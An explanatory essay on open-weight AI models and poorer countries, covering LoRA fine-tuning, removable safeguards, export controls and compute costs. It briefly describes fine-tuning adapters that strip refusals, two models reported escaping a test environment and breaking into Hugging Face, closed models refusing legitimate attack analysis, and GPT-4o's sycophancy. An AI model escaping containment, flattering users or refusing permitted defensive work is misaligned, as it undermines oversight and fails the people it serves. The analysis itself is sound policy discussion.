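# Open AI model weights for poorer countries and the problem of removable safeguards

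## Open weights, safety training and fine-tuning

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Training a large model costs more than most universities, companies and governments can spend, but copying a finished one costs very little. Supporters therefore see open weights as a way to help poorer countries, whose developers can adapt a model to their own languages and needs without asking its maker for permission. Critics point out that the maker also gives up control over safeguards against harmful use.

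### What a developer publishes

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies these by large tables of other numbers, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The numbers in the tables are called weights, or parameters. They start at random values, and training adjusts them little by little, over enormous amounts of text, until the predictions are good. The trained weights are stored in a file, which a fairly short program can load to run the model. Almost everything the model can do, from French grammar to organic chemistry, depends on the weights.

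OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that the company released in August 2025. The larger has 116.8 billion weights. Training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, or about 240 years on a single H100. The finished model takes up roughly 65 gigabytes and runs on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs in 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

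Other published models are far too big for that. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Just holding it in memory would take about twenty of those 80-gigabyte processors, so although anyone may have a copy, far fewer people can run it.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is misleading. Open-source software comes with code that a programmer can read, edit and rebuild. A file of weights contains only numbers, with no line of code that someone could delete to remove a particular behaviour, so changing the model mostly means training it further. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also disclose the training data and the code that produced the weights. This distinction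 matters to researchers who want to reproduce a model, but much less for safeguards, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and retrain it.

Most releases carry a licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, along with a usage policy. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under the equally permissive MIT licence, but added a requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name. Terms like these constrain companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they place no technical limit on what the model can do.

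The alternative to publishing a model's weights is hosted access. The model stays on its provider's computers, and users send it text and get text back through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can charge for each request, record it, refuse it or close the user's account. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it offered only hosted access. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had outrun its computing capacity. A week after that, it published the weights, which let any organisation with enough chips host the model itself or sell access to it. A model can therefore be both open-weight and hosted, and developers have several options between publishing the weights and offering only hosted access.

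### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones. On 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, about three months behind the best closed models by the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The American leader was Ergo, which Amazon had published two days earlier. When Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, it ran several open-weight rivals through DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, and reported the percentage of tasks that each model solved at the first attempt:

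| Model | Maker | Country | DeepSWE score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 77.9 |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States | 74.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | China | 69.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 59.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States | 56.6 |

Amazon had an interest in the result, though its table puts a competitor first. The table omits two Chinese families, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) describes as among the most capable open-weight models.

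Small teams seldom adapt the models at the top of such rankings. Work on neglected languages tends to start from models with a few billion to a few tens of billions of weights, which fit on hardware a university can rent.

### Where the safeguards sit

A safeguard is any measure against harmful use. The important distinction is between safeguards in the model's weights and those in the system around them.

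The effects of safety training are stored in a model's weights. After its first round of training, a model only continues text, and it will continue a recipe for nerve gas as readily as harmless text. Developers then train it again to behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual two steps. In the first, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores reflect several things, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. If refusing to explain how to make nerve gas scores well and explaining it scores badly, the model learns to refuse.

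OpenAI trained gpt-oss in this way to refuse a wide range of requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal. The training changed the model's weights, so anyone who downloads gpt-oss gets a model that refuses by default. But the same weights also encode what the model knows about grammar and chemistry, so the developer has no separate safety component to seal.

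The other safeguards operate outside the model. An external filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks requests before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks those that look dangerous. Account checks establish who the user is. Monitoring looks for patterns over time, such as one customer asking for the steps of an attack in many harmless-looking pieces. With hosted access, all these safeguards run on the provider's machines, so the user cannot change or remove them.

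Whoever runs a downloaded model also controls the software around it. A developer can publish a good filter with the weights, and many deployers will welcome it, but a user who doesn't want it can leave it off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools valuable to release but trivial to disable. Honest users are affected too. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that some developers will have to add safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products. A clinic that uses gpt-oss to answer patients' questions gets the refusals trained into the model, but has to build or find the filter and monitoring itself.

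Control over safeguards also has defensive uses. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from carrying one out. According to Brookings, the company made more progress with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

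### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, such as a few thousand questions and answers in the target language, to change its behaviour or skills. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) explains that this works well but takes a lot of computing power, because many current models have tens of billions of weights to update.

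Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets most of the benefit for much less. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, began from a guess: the change that fine-tuning makes to a table of weights is much simpler than the table itself. They therefore froze the original table, W₀, and trained only a correction to it, which they wrote as the product of two thin tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

Take a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical size inside a mid-sized model. Let B have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The shared dimension, 16, is the rank. Then the count of numbers to train is:

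- full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- LoRA at rank 16: (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% of the full count

Multiplying B by A gives a full-size table, so all 16.8 million weights can still change, but not independently. At rank 1, the correction would be like a school multiplication table, in which one column and one row of numbers determine every entry. Rank 16 adds up sixteen such tables. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, the user can permanently add BA to W₀, and the adapted model then runs at the same speed as the original.

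Tests by Hu and colleagues supported the guess. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, a 175-billion-weight model from 2020, even in tables 12,288 numbers wide. Across the models they tested, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. It also shrank the file that stores one adaptation of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

LoRA saves much less computation than one might expect from the 0.8%, because every training example still has to pass through the whole model. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, which reports work from the company Thinking Machines Lab, says that LoRA needs about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning for the same quality. It saves more memory, because training software keeps extra running records for every number it adjusts but none for frozen numbers. For GPT-3, this reduced the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350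 gigabytes. LoRA's main effect is therefore to allow fine-tuning on machines with less memory.

That can determine whether a small team's project happens. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) describes adapting several models to Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, on a single 24-gigabyte processor rented through Google's Colab service. Full fine-tuning of the generative models above 2.7 billion weights was not feasible on that processor, but rank-16 LoRA was, with the frozen weights compressed to four bits each. *GemMaroc* (2025) used the same rank to teach Moroccan Arabic to a 27-billion-weight version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

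Hausa illustrates why people fine-tune open-weight models. Tens of millions of people in West Africa speak it, but it is a low-resource language, with little digital text for training. *HausaNLP* (2025) attributes the weak performance of large models in Hausa partly to that scarcity and partly to biased or badly built datasets. A university that wants a model with better Hausa can train an adapter for an open-weight model on Hausa instructions paired with good answers. Researchers already use this task to test LoRA methods, for instance in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026).

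Fine-tuning involves the same arithmetic whatever the examples contain. Someone who replaces the Hausa questions with dangerous requests, and the good answers with compliant ones, trains the same 131,072 numbers per table on the same rented processor and gets an adapter that suppresses refusals. The adapter is small enough to share as easily as a video clip. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Some providers of hosted models also sell fine-tuning, and they can inspect the examples that pass through their computers, whereas nobody else sees the examples used on a private machine.

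### Why a release cannot be undone

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which it says took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to do anything to get the old model back.

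Three months later OpenAI published gpt-oss. If outsiders had then found a comparable fault in it, OpenAI could have released a corrected version and asked Hugging Face to take down the old one, which would have made the old one harder to find. But every existing copy would have kept working, because a downloaded model can run without contacting its maker. Casper and colleagues, who draw the same contrast, put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. OpenAI knew when it released the models that it could not disable downloaded copies, and its earlier testing for deliberate misuse took this into account. It fine-tuned its own copies of the larger model for biological and cyber harm to see how dangerous they could become.

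The GPT-4o episode counts both for and against hosted access. OpenAI's checks before launch missed the fault. Central control let the company withdraw the bad version in a day, but it had also let the company push that version out to users in two days. Someone who runs gpt-oss on their own machine gets only the updates they choose, so they can also miss updates they ought to have.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people who could never afford to train a large model can run one and adapt it for their own purposes without anyone's permission. Anyone can also remove the model's safety training at about the same low cost, and the developer cannot recall the published weights.

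## The argument for releasing weights as help to poorer countries

A developer that has already paid to train a strong model could help a great many people at small extra expense by letting them copy it. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI can bring large gains in health, schooling, farming and public administration.
2. Poorer countries cannot train such models themselves.
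3. Hosted access leaves them exposed, because a foreign provider sets the price, chooses which languages to support, holds their data and can withdraw the service.
4. Open weights remove that exposure.
5. Those who can share at low cost should do so.

If all five premises hold, developers of strong models should publish the weights. Premises 1 and 2 mostly need more careful wording. The main disagreements are about premises 3, 4 and 5.

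### Expected gains and the cost of training

According to *An Open Door*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the world will need another 44 million teachers by 2030, a third of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and may be short of 10 million health workers. The report also puts farming at 42 to 48% of Africa's workforce but only 17% of GDP on average. CSIS expects AI to help through telemedicine, disease detection, crop monitoring, weather forecasting and chatbots that answer pupils' questions about their own curriculum.

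Premise 1 is a reasonable forecast, but these figures measure how much help people need, not how much AI would supply. A chatbot cannot set a broken arm, and a district without teachers may also lack phones and electricity.

Forecasts give developing countries a small share of AI's economic benefits. CSIS cites a projection of 3% for Latin America and a combined 8% for Africa, Oceania and the less developed Asian markets outside China. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) cites an estimate that developing countries other than China will receive $1.7 trillion out of $15.7 trillion by 2030. Both shares are about 11%, so they may well come from the same projection and should not count as two pieces of evidence.

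On premise 2, CSIS reports that the cost of training the leading models has grown two- to threefold a year for nine years. A 2025 Brookings essay on AI safety research in Africa cites an estimate that the largest training runs could cost more than $1 billion by 2027. As a cheaper example, Effoduh and colleagues point to DeepSeek, which announced in late 2024 that it had trained a leading model for about $6 million. That sum covered only the final training run, not the research and trial runs before it. CSIS also mentions competing models from the Middle East, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

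A poorer country can train some kind of model, but it cannot easily keep training models close to the best ones without taking money from something else. CSIS gives the example of Argentina, whose president wants the country to lead its region in AI even as the government cuts funding for education and science and good engineers leave.

### What hosted access exposes a country to

A customer of a closed model usually has one company to bargain with. If the price doubles, the customer can pay, use less or switch to a different model. But several companies can host the same open-weight model and undercut one another. According to the Brookings essay, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, costs about 3% as much to run as comparable closed models.

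But hosted access can be cheap too. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models abroad partly to low prices, and many of their users never download the weights. Users are exposed when they depend on a single seller, and a licence can bring back some of that dependence even when the weights are open. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot.

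The provider of a hosted model decides which languages to train and test it in based on commercial priorities, and customers can only ask for more. Effoduh and colleagues cite speech recognition for Zulu and Yoruba as work that large companies have little commercial reason to do well. Some providers sell fine-tuning, which lets customers partly work around this, but the providers set the terms.

The text that people send to a hosted model also usually goes abroad. CSIS lists data sovereignty, a country's control over data about its own people, among the major risks of depending on foreign models. The provider decides how long to keep the text. For Fable 5, one of its two strongest models in June 2026, the American company Anthropic required customer data to be kept for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A hospital that sent patients' records to Fable 5 would have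 benefited from that monitoring, but the retention it depended on would also have left a month of records with a foreign company.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The worry that access to models could be withdrawn was fairly abstract until 12 June 2026. That day, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

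The order named foreigners, but the shutdown affected everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the government allowed some "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026), and it restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Customers abroad had waited 19 days, compared with two weeks for a few American organisations.

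Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws, and concluded that other public models could find them too. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion. A customer in Nairobi had lost the service regardless of who was right.

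The episode is good evidence that a party outside the contract can end hosted access within hours. An article in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, describes it as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it. The episode is weaker evidence of harm to poorer countries. The government did not single them out, and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor. Both withdrawn models were also new, so few schools or clinics could have depended on them.

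Other developers saw a chance to promote their models. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised that any business could run it on its own hardware, regardless of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. Lawfare treats all three announcements as responses to the order. Models take longer than two days to build, so the order can explain at most when these were announced and how they were advertised.

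The advertising appealed to a desire for AI sovereignty that had been growing for some time. CSIS loosely defines AI sovereignty as a country's efforts to develop, control and govern its own AI without depending entirely on foreign support. Those efforts can include building data centres, writing rules and training models in local dialects. A sovereign model is one that a country builds or adapts under its own direction, and adapting someone else's open weights is far cheaper than building a model.

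### What a downloaded copy secures

A weight file protects its holder against a repeat of June 2026. Sharma contrasts it with a network switch from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, because the holder of a weight file can copy it, run it on their own machines and keep it forever. They can also fine-tune the model for a neglected language, keep the data in the country and pay only for computing.

Much of this depends on who owns the computers that run the model. Many developers in poorer countries have no suitable processors of their own, and Sharma notes that African sovereign-AI projects rely heavily on American cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet. A ministry that runs the Chinese model Qwen on a rented server in Virginia still sends its data abroad, and the server's owner must obey US government orders. According to Sharma, the Trump administration was reportedly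 considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

That ministry would still be better off than a customer of Fable 5. If it found a host in another country with spare processors, it could copy the weights there and keep using the same model.

Governments can also pressure each other directly. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, DeepSeek's model running on Huawei chips, but retracted the announcement within a day amid American pressure. Having the weights did not protect Malaysia from that pressure.

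Premise 4 is therefore too broad. Open weights remove the risk that a country will lose a model it already holds. They also reduce its exposure to problems with price, language and data location, to the extent that it controls the machines running the model.

### Dependence on the next release

A country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them, but it cannot make a developer release a better model. The Brookings essay objects that developers alone decide what to share and with whom, so African researchers who rely on shared models still depend on those companies and their home countries. One such researcher, Sienka Dounia, described being met with scepticism when asking developers for access. The essay also cites OpenAI and Mistral, which had both become less open by 2024. Both have since released open-weight models again, but the developers who build on these models had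 no say in either change.

Governments can change course as well. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It exempted 18 allies, none of them African. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before it was due to take effect.

Beijing's decisions now matter more because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Nine days after that report, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took to settle the matter. Webster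 (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called in that speech for AI to stay secure and controllable. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a compromise in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later that month, treats the draft as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. But AsiaOne reports that the draft would exempt technology already released openly, simplify licensing for open-source exports and leave most AI technology freely exportable. Six days later an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that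 DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public consultation closed on 15 November. Open release remains possible under the draft, but the state now has a procedure it could use to refuse it.

The American and Chinese measures have opposite targets. The June order cut off hosted access, and a similar order could not have disabled weights that people had already downloaded. China's draft would leave websites, apps and APIs alone and restrict the transfer of certain models to computers abroad. If Beijing tightened the draft, a country waiting for the next set of Chinese weights might be offered only a hosted version, and would still face the risk of losing access that it had hoped to escape.

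Sharma thinks the dependence will extend beyond the weights, and draws a parallel with telecoms. In 2006 the Chinese manufacturer ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without requiring it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the contracts without competition and lost bargaining power, and it later had to split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei to regain some of it. Sharma thinks free weights now play the role that cheap credit played then. The costly items are the chips, cloud services and trained engineers around the model, and Chinese companies also supply these. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa.

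For now, as Sharma concedes, the dependence is weak. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry could retrain on an American model within months. Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases. Part of the difficulty of switching is technical, because a LoRA adapter fits only one base model. A Hausa adapter for Qwen is useless on Gemma, but a team that keeps the Hausa questions and answers it trained on can use them to train an adapter for the new base.

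Supporters can also reply that a downloaded copy keeps working after its maker stops publishing. How long it stays useful depends on the task. A model that translates school lessons into Hausa will do it as well in 2030 as it does today, but one that defends a ministry's network will fall behind as attackers get newer models. Even then, a holder of weights can lose access only to the next model, while a user of hosted access can lose the current one too. Free weights do not make a country self-sufficient, as the dependence objection holds, but that is no reason to prefer hosted access.

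### Charity, justice and self-interest

Premise 5 applies only to those who can share with little downside. Copying is nearly free, but a developer that publishes its best model also lets competitors sell access to it, and CSIS notes that this gives developers a financial reason to keep their most advanced models private. A developer loses much less by releasing last year's model, or if it earns its money from something else. Possible harm to third parties is also a downside, and the argument against release depends on it. Even when the downside is small, there are three grounds for saying that a developer should share, and they lead to different obligations.

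One ground for releasing weights is charity. A charitable giver helps because the need is great and the sacrifice small, and decides how much to give, to whom and for how long. On this view, a developer that publishes a two-year-old model is generous but owes the recipients no further releases, so an appeal to charity does not resolve the dependence objection.

Effoduh and colleagues reject charity as the basis. They argue from distributive justice, the part of ethics concerned with who should get what, that closing the gap in AI is a duty of international cooperation. In law they rely on two articles of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and Article 2(1) commits states to work towards the treaty's rights step by step, including through international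 assistance. In philosophy they draw on John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they help the worst off, and on the capabilities approach, which judges a society by what its people are actually able to do and be. They turn the duty into four tests:

- **Benefits:** how the gains from AI are divided
- **Costs:** who bears the expense and the burdens
- **Voice in standards:** whether poorer countries help to write the rules
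- **Capacity:** whether they end up more able to do the work themselves

On this ground a recipient can complain if help stops without good reason or arrives in a form that nobody local can use. But it is hard to show that a developer has this duty. The covenant binds the states that have ratified it, which include China but not the United States, and it does not directly bind companies such as Moonshot or OpenAI. It is also hard to base the duty on Rawls, who in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) declined to apply his principle about the worst off to relations between countries and defended only a limited duty to help struggling societies set up decent institutions. Those who want a stronger duty have to argue that he was wrong, as several of his followers have.

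A duty of justice does not have to take the form of publishing weights either. Effoduh and colleagues list open-weight strategies as one tool among several, alongside phased access to computing, finance that mixes public and private money, data centres sited near renewable power, and a larger role in standards bodies. Justice may also require far more of a rich country than publishing weights.

The remaining reason to release weights is the giver's own interest, which explains most of the releases so far. Sharma describes Qwen as a funnel into Alibaba's cloud business, and says that Moonshot's income from its paid API has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. Cheung and Wang add that the Chinese state has its own reasons, since open weights help China make up for a shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to optimise for. American supporters also appeal to national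 interest. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter also backed by Nvidia, Meta and more than 230 other organisations, presents open source as a foundation on which generations of American engineers have built. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warns in *Two Loops* (2026) that American developers risk losing the worldwide user base and, with it, the ability to set technical standards.

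A developer that releases weights out of self-interest owes its users only what the licence promises. The release may still help them, and while the developer's interest lasts, that help can be more reliable than charity, because the developer would lose something by stopping. But the interest can end, since giving models away suits a company that is behind and wants users. If Chinese developers caught up with the American leaders, or obtained all the chips they wanted, they would have less reason to keep publishing their best work. A government that adopts these models would do better to ask what the developer gains from the release, and for how long, than whether it means well.

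### Other forms of help

Supporters of premise 5 could accept the duty to share but prefer to meet it another way. Publishing weights has three main alternatives.

Under subsidised hosted access, a donor, a government or the provider pays some or all of the usage fees. A health ministry might get free use of a leading model for five years. It would not need its own processors, and the provider's filters and monitoring would stay in place, which matters to people who think open release is dangerous. However, the provider could still withdraw access, and the subsidy could end.

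In shared computing, several institutions or countries pool processors and divide the time on them. The Brookings essay reports proposals for the African Union and its members to set up open access to computing. Effoduh and colleagues suggest that governments could require new data centres to reserve some capacity for schools and public bodies at a discount.

In a benefit-sharing agreement, developers or their governments promise other countries a defined share of AI's benefits, such as money, model access, training or seats on a governing body. The Brookings essay calls for such commitments globally but does not specify their terms. Public health has a working example in a 2011 World Health Organization framework, under which vaccine makers that receive influenza virus samples promise to set aside part of their output in a pandemic. The bargain works because manufacturers want the samples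 that countries supply. African researchers might also have something to offer developers. The Brookings essay suggests that they could gain access to models by testing them in languages that developers neglect.

The four tests give a rough comparison:

| Form of help | Benefits | Costs | Voice in standards | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | Go to anyone able to run the model | Developer pays for training, user for running and adapting | None over the original model, full control of the local version | Practice in adapting and running models |
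| Subsidised hosted access | Go to anyone with a connection, while funding lasts | Donor or provider pays | None | Practice in using models |
| Shared computing | Go to institutions that get time on the machines | Members and donors pay | Members run the facility | Practice in running and training models |
| Benefit-sharing agreement | Depend on the terms | Depend on the terms | Possible, if the terms include it | Depends on the terms |

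Open weights do best on local control and worst on giving recipients a say in the original model, since the developer has made every decision about it before releasing it. Only a benefit-sharing agreement could oblige a developer to provide the next model as well as the current one. It is therefore the only form of help that directly answers the objection that recipients would remain dependent on the developer, though it is also the form developers have the least reason to agree to.

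These forms of help can be combined. CSIS suggests that countries or regions build shared facilities for training open models to fit local needs, which would provide both free weights and pooled processors. Without the processors, a ministry may be unable to run a model even if it has a copy.

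## What developers in poorer countries can do with downloaded weights

Processors are only part of what a developer needs to use a downloaded model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a model available, from access, which also requires resources, technical usability and utility. Resources include chips, power and money. Technical usability means that the user has the tools and skills to run and adapt the model, and utility means that the output is good enough for the job. A health helpline in Malawi might lack a suitable computer, someone to set it up, or a model that works well enough in Chichewa.

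### Chips, power and connections

The resources a model needs depend mostly on its size. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight H100 chips even when compressed to eight bits per weight. Those chips cost about $200,000, not including the server. DeepSeek published small models trained to imitate its R1 model, and one with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer.

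The best-known figures on African developers come from Zindi, a network of African data scientists. In *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, Tsado and Lee (2024) analysed usage data on 11,000 of its members and found that 1% had GPUs in their offices and 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud. Most of those who paid could afford about $1,000 a month, which bought roughly two hours a day on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The other 95% worked on ordinary laptops or used the free version of Google's Colab. The Brookings essay repeated these figures in February 2025.

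The shares are now two years old, and they describe people who were already active in data science, so access among the wider population was surely worse. Tsado and Lee also run organisations that seek investment in African computing. The 2024 figure of two hours a day for $1,000 a month works out at about $17 an hour. On 29 November 2026 Spheron, a GPU rental company, offered the faster H100 for $2.65 an hour, according to its guide *GPU Cloud Providers in Africa 2026* (2026). At that price $1,000 a month buys more than 12 hours a day, but on machines outside Africa. allAfrica reports that renting an H100 in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, against a world average of $7.32. A developer whose data must stay on the continent therefore gets about two and a half hours a day for $1,000 a month, hardly more than in 2024, though on a better chip.

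The Brookings essay is probably also wrong about the price of an A100, which it puts at 75% of GDP per head in Kenya, 69% in Senegal and 22% in South Africa. Kenya's GDP per head is a little over $2,000, so 75% of it is roughly $1,600. That would buy a good gaming card, but an A100 has typically sold for $10,000 or more. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, gives the same percentages for Kenya and Senegal but refers only to "a GPU". So does Egypt Independent, which traces the Kenyan figure to AI4D, an African AI development programme. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $25,000, which is more than ten times Kenya's GDP per head.

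The local supply of AI chips is growing from a very low base. Spheron found that, as of July 2026, neither Amazon, Google nor Microsoft offered self-service rental of H100 or newer GPUs in an African region. Google's own AI chips were not available on the continent either, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026). The African company Cassava had 3,000 GPUs running in South Africa by mid-2026, out of a planned 12,000, but had committed all of them to business customers. *SA gets a 400-GPU AI cloud* (Goldstuck, 2026) describes a smaller South African service that opened in September.

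In Nigeria, Tsado now sells time on locally hosted GPUs. One customer, a team working on gender bias in African-language data, reported paying about 30% less than it would have for the alternatives it considered. It also avoided queues of several weeks on foreign clouds (AfricaNewsAnalysis, *How a former Nvidia employee is ensuring Africa has access to AI*, 2026). Other developing countries are much better supplied. India's government has a shared pool of more than 34,000 GPUs (Sahasranamam, *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI*).

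Buying more chips will not help much without electricity. Africa has 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity, and Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026) ranks power ahead of capital and chips as the bottleneck that takes longest to clear. The law firm expects African capacity to triple by 2030, which would only keep pace with growth elsewhere. In Kenya, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a geothermal data centre that would start at 100 megawatts and grow to a gigawatt, a third of what the country generates. G42 reportedly wanted the government to guarantee the full expansion, and the project did not go ahead. Tsado and Miller (2025) warn that new data centres in Africa could stand empty unless affordable GPUs, reliable power and demand arrive together.

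Small users have more basic problems with electricity and internet access. Brookings reports that only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and that the region averages 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. In South Sudan, Burundi and the Central African Republic, fewer than 13% of people use the internet. A laptop with a charged battery can run a small downloaded model through a blackout or a broken connection, whereas a hosted model is useless without a link to the provider.

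### What it costs to run a small model

Suppose a Malawian health service wants to answer patients' questions in Chichewa with a model of 12 billion weights. At eight bits per weight the model takes up 12 gigabytes. Solaiman and colleagues suggest allowing about 20% more memory while a model is running, which makes about 14 gigabytes and fits on a 16-gigabyte gaming card. Let each request use 750 tokens (words or word fragments) for the question and instructions, and 250 for the answer. A thousand requests then use a million tokens, and hosted access to a model costs:

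cost per 1,000 requests = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price

where both prices are per million tokens. Solaiman and colleagues list DeepSeek V3 at $0.27 for input and $1.10 for output, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 and $15. A thousand requests therefore cost $0.48 with DeepSeek and $6.00 with Claude. These prices date from early 2025, so the comparison is only as good as they are. If hosted prices halve, every break-even volume below doubles.

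The service could instead buy a computer. Assume $1,500 for the card and $1,000 for the rest of the machine, spread over three years, plus electricity for a steady 300 watts at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Or it could rent an H100 day and night, at either the Spheron price or the African one. Each option in the table also includes 100 hours on a rented H100 to adapt the model, spread over the first year. Dividing the monthly cost by the hosted cost per thousand requests gives the volume above which running the model is cheaper:

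| Where the model runs | Monthly cost | Break-even at DeepSeek's price | Break-even at Claude's price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own computer with a gaming card | $135 | 280,000 requests | 22,000 requests |
| H100 rented abroad, $2.65 an hour | $1,930 | 4.0 million | 320,000 |
| H100 rented in Africa, $13.55 an hour | $9,870 | 20.7 million | 1.6 million |

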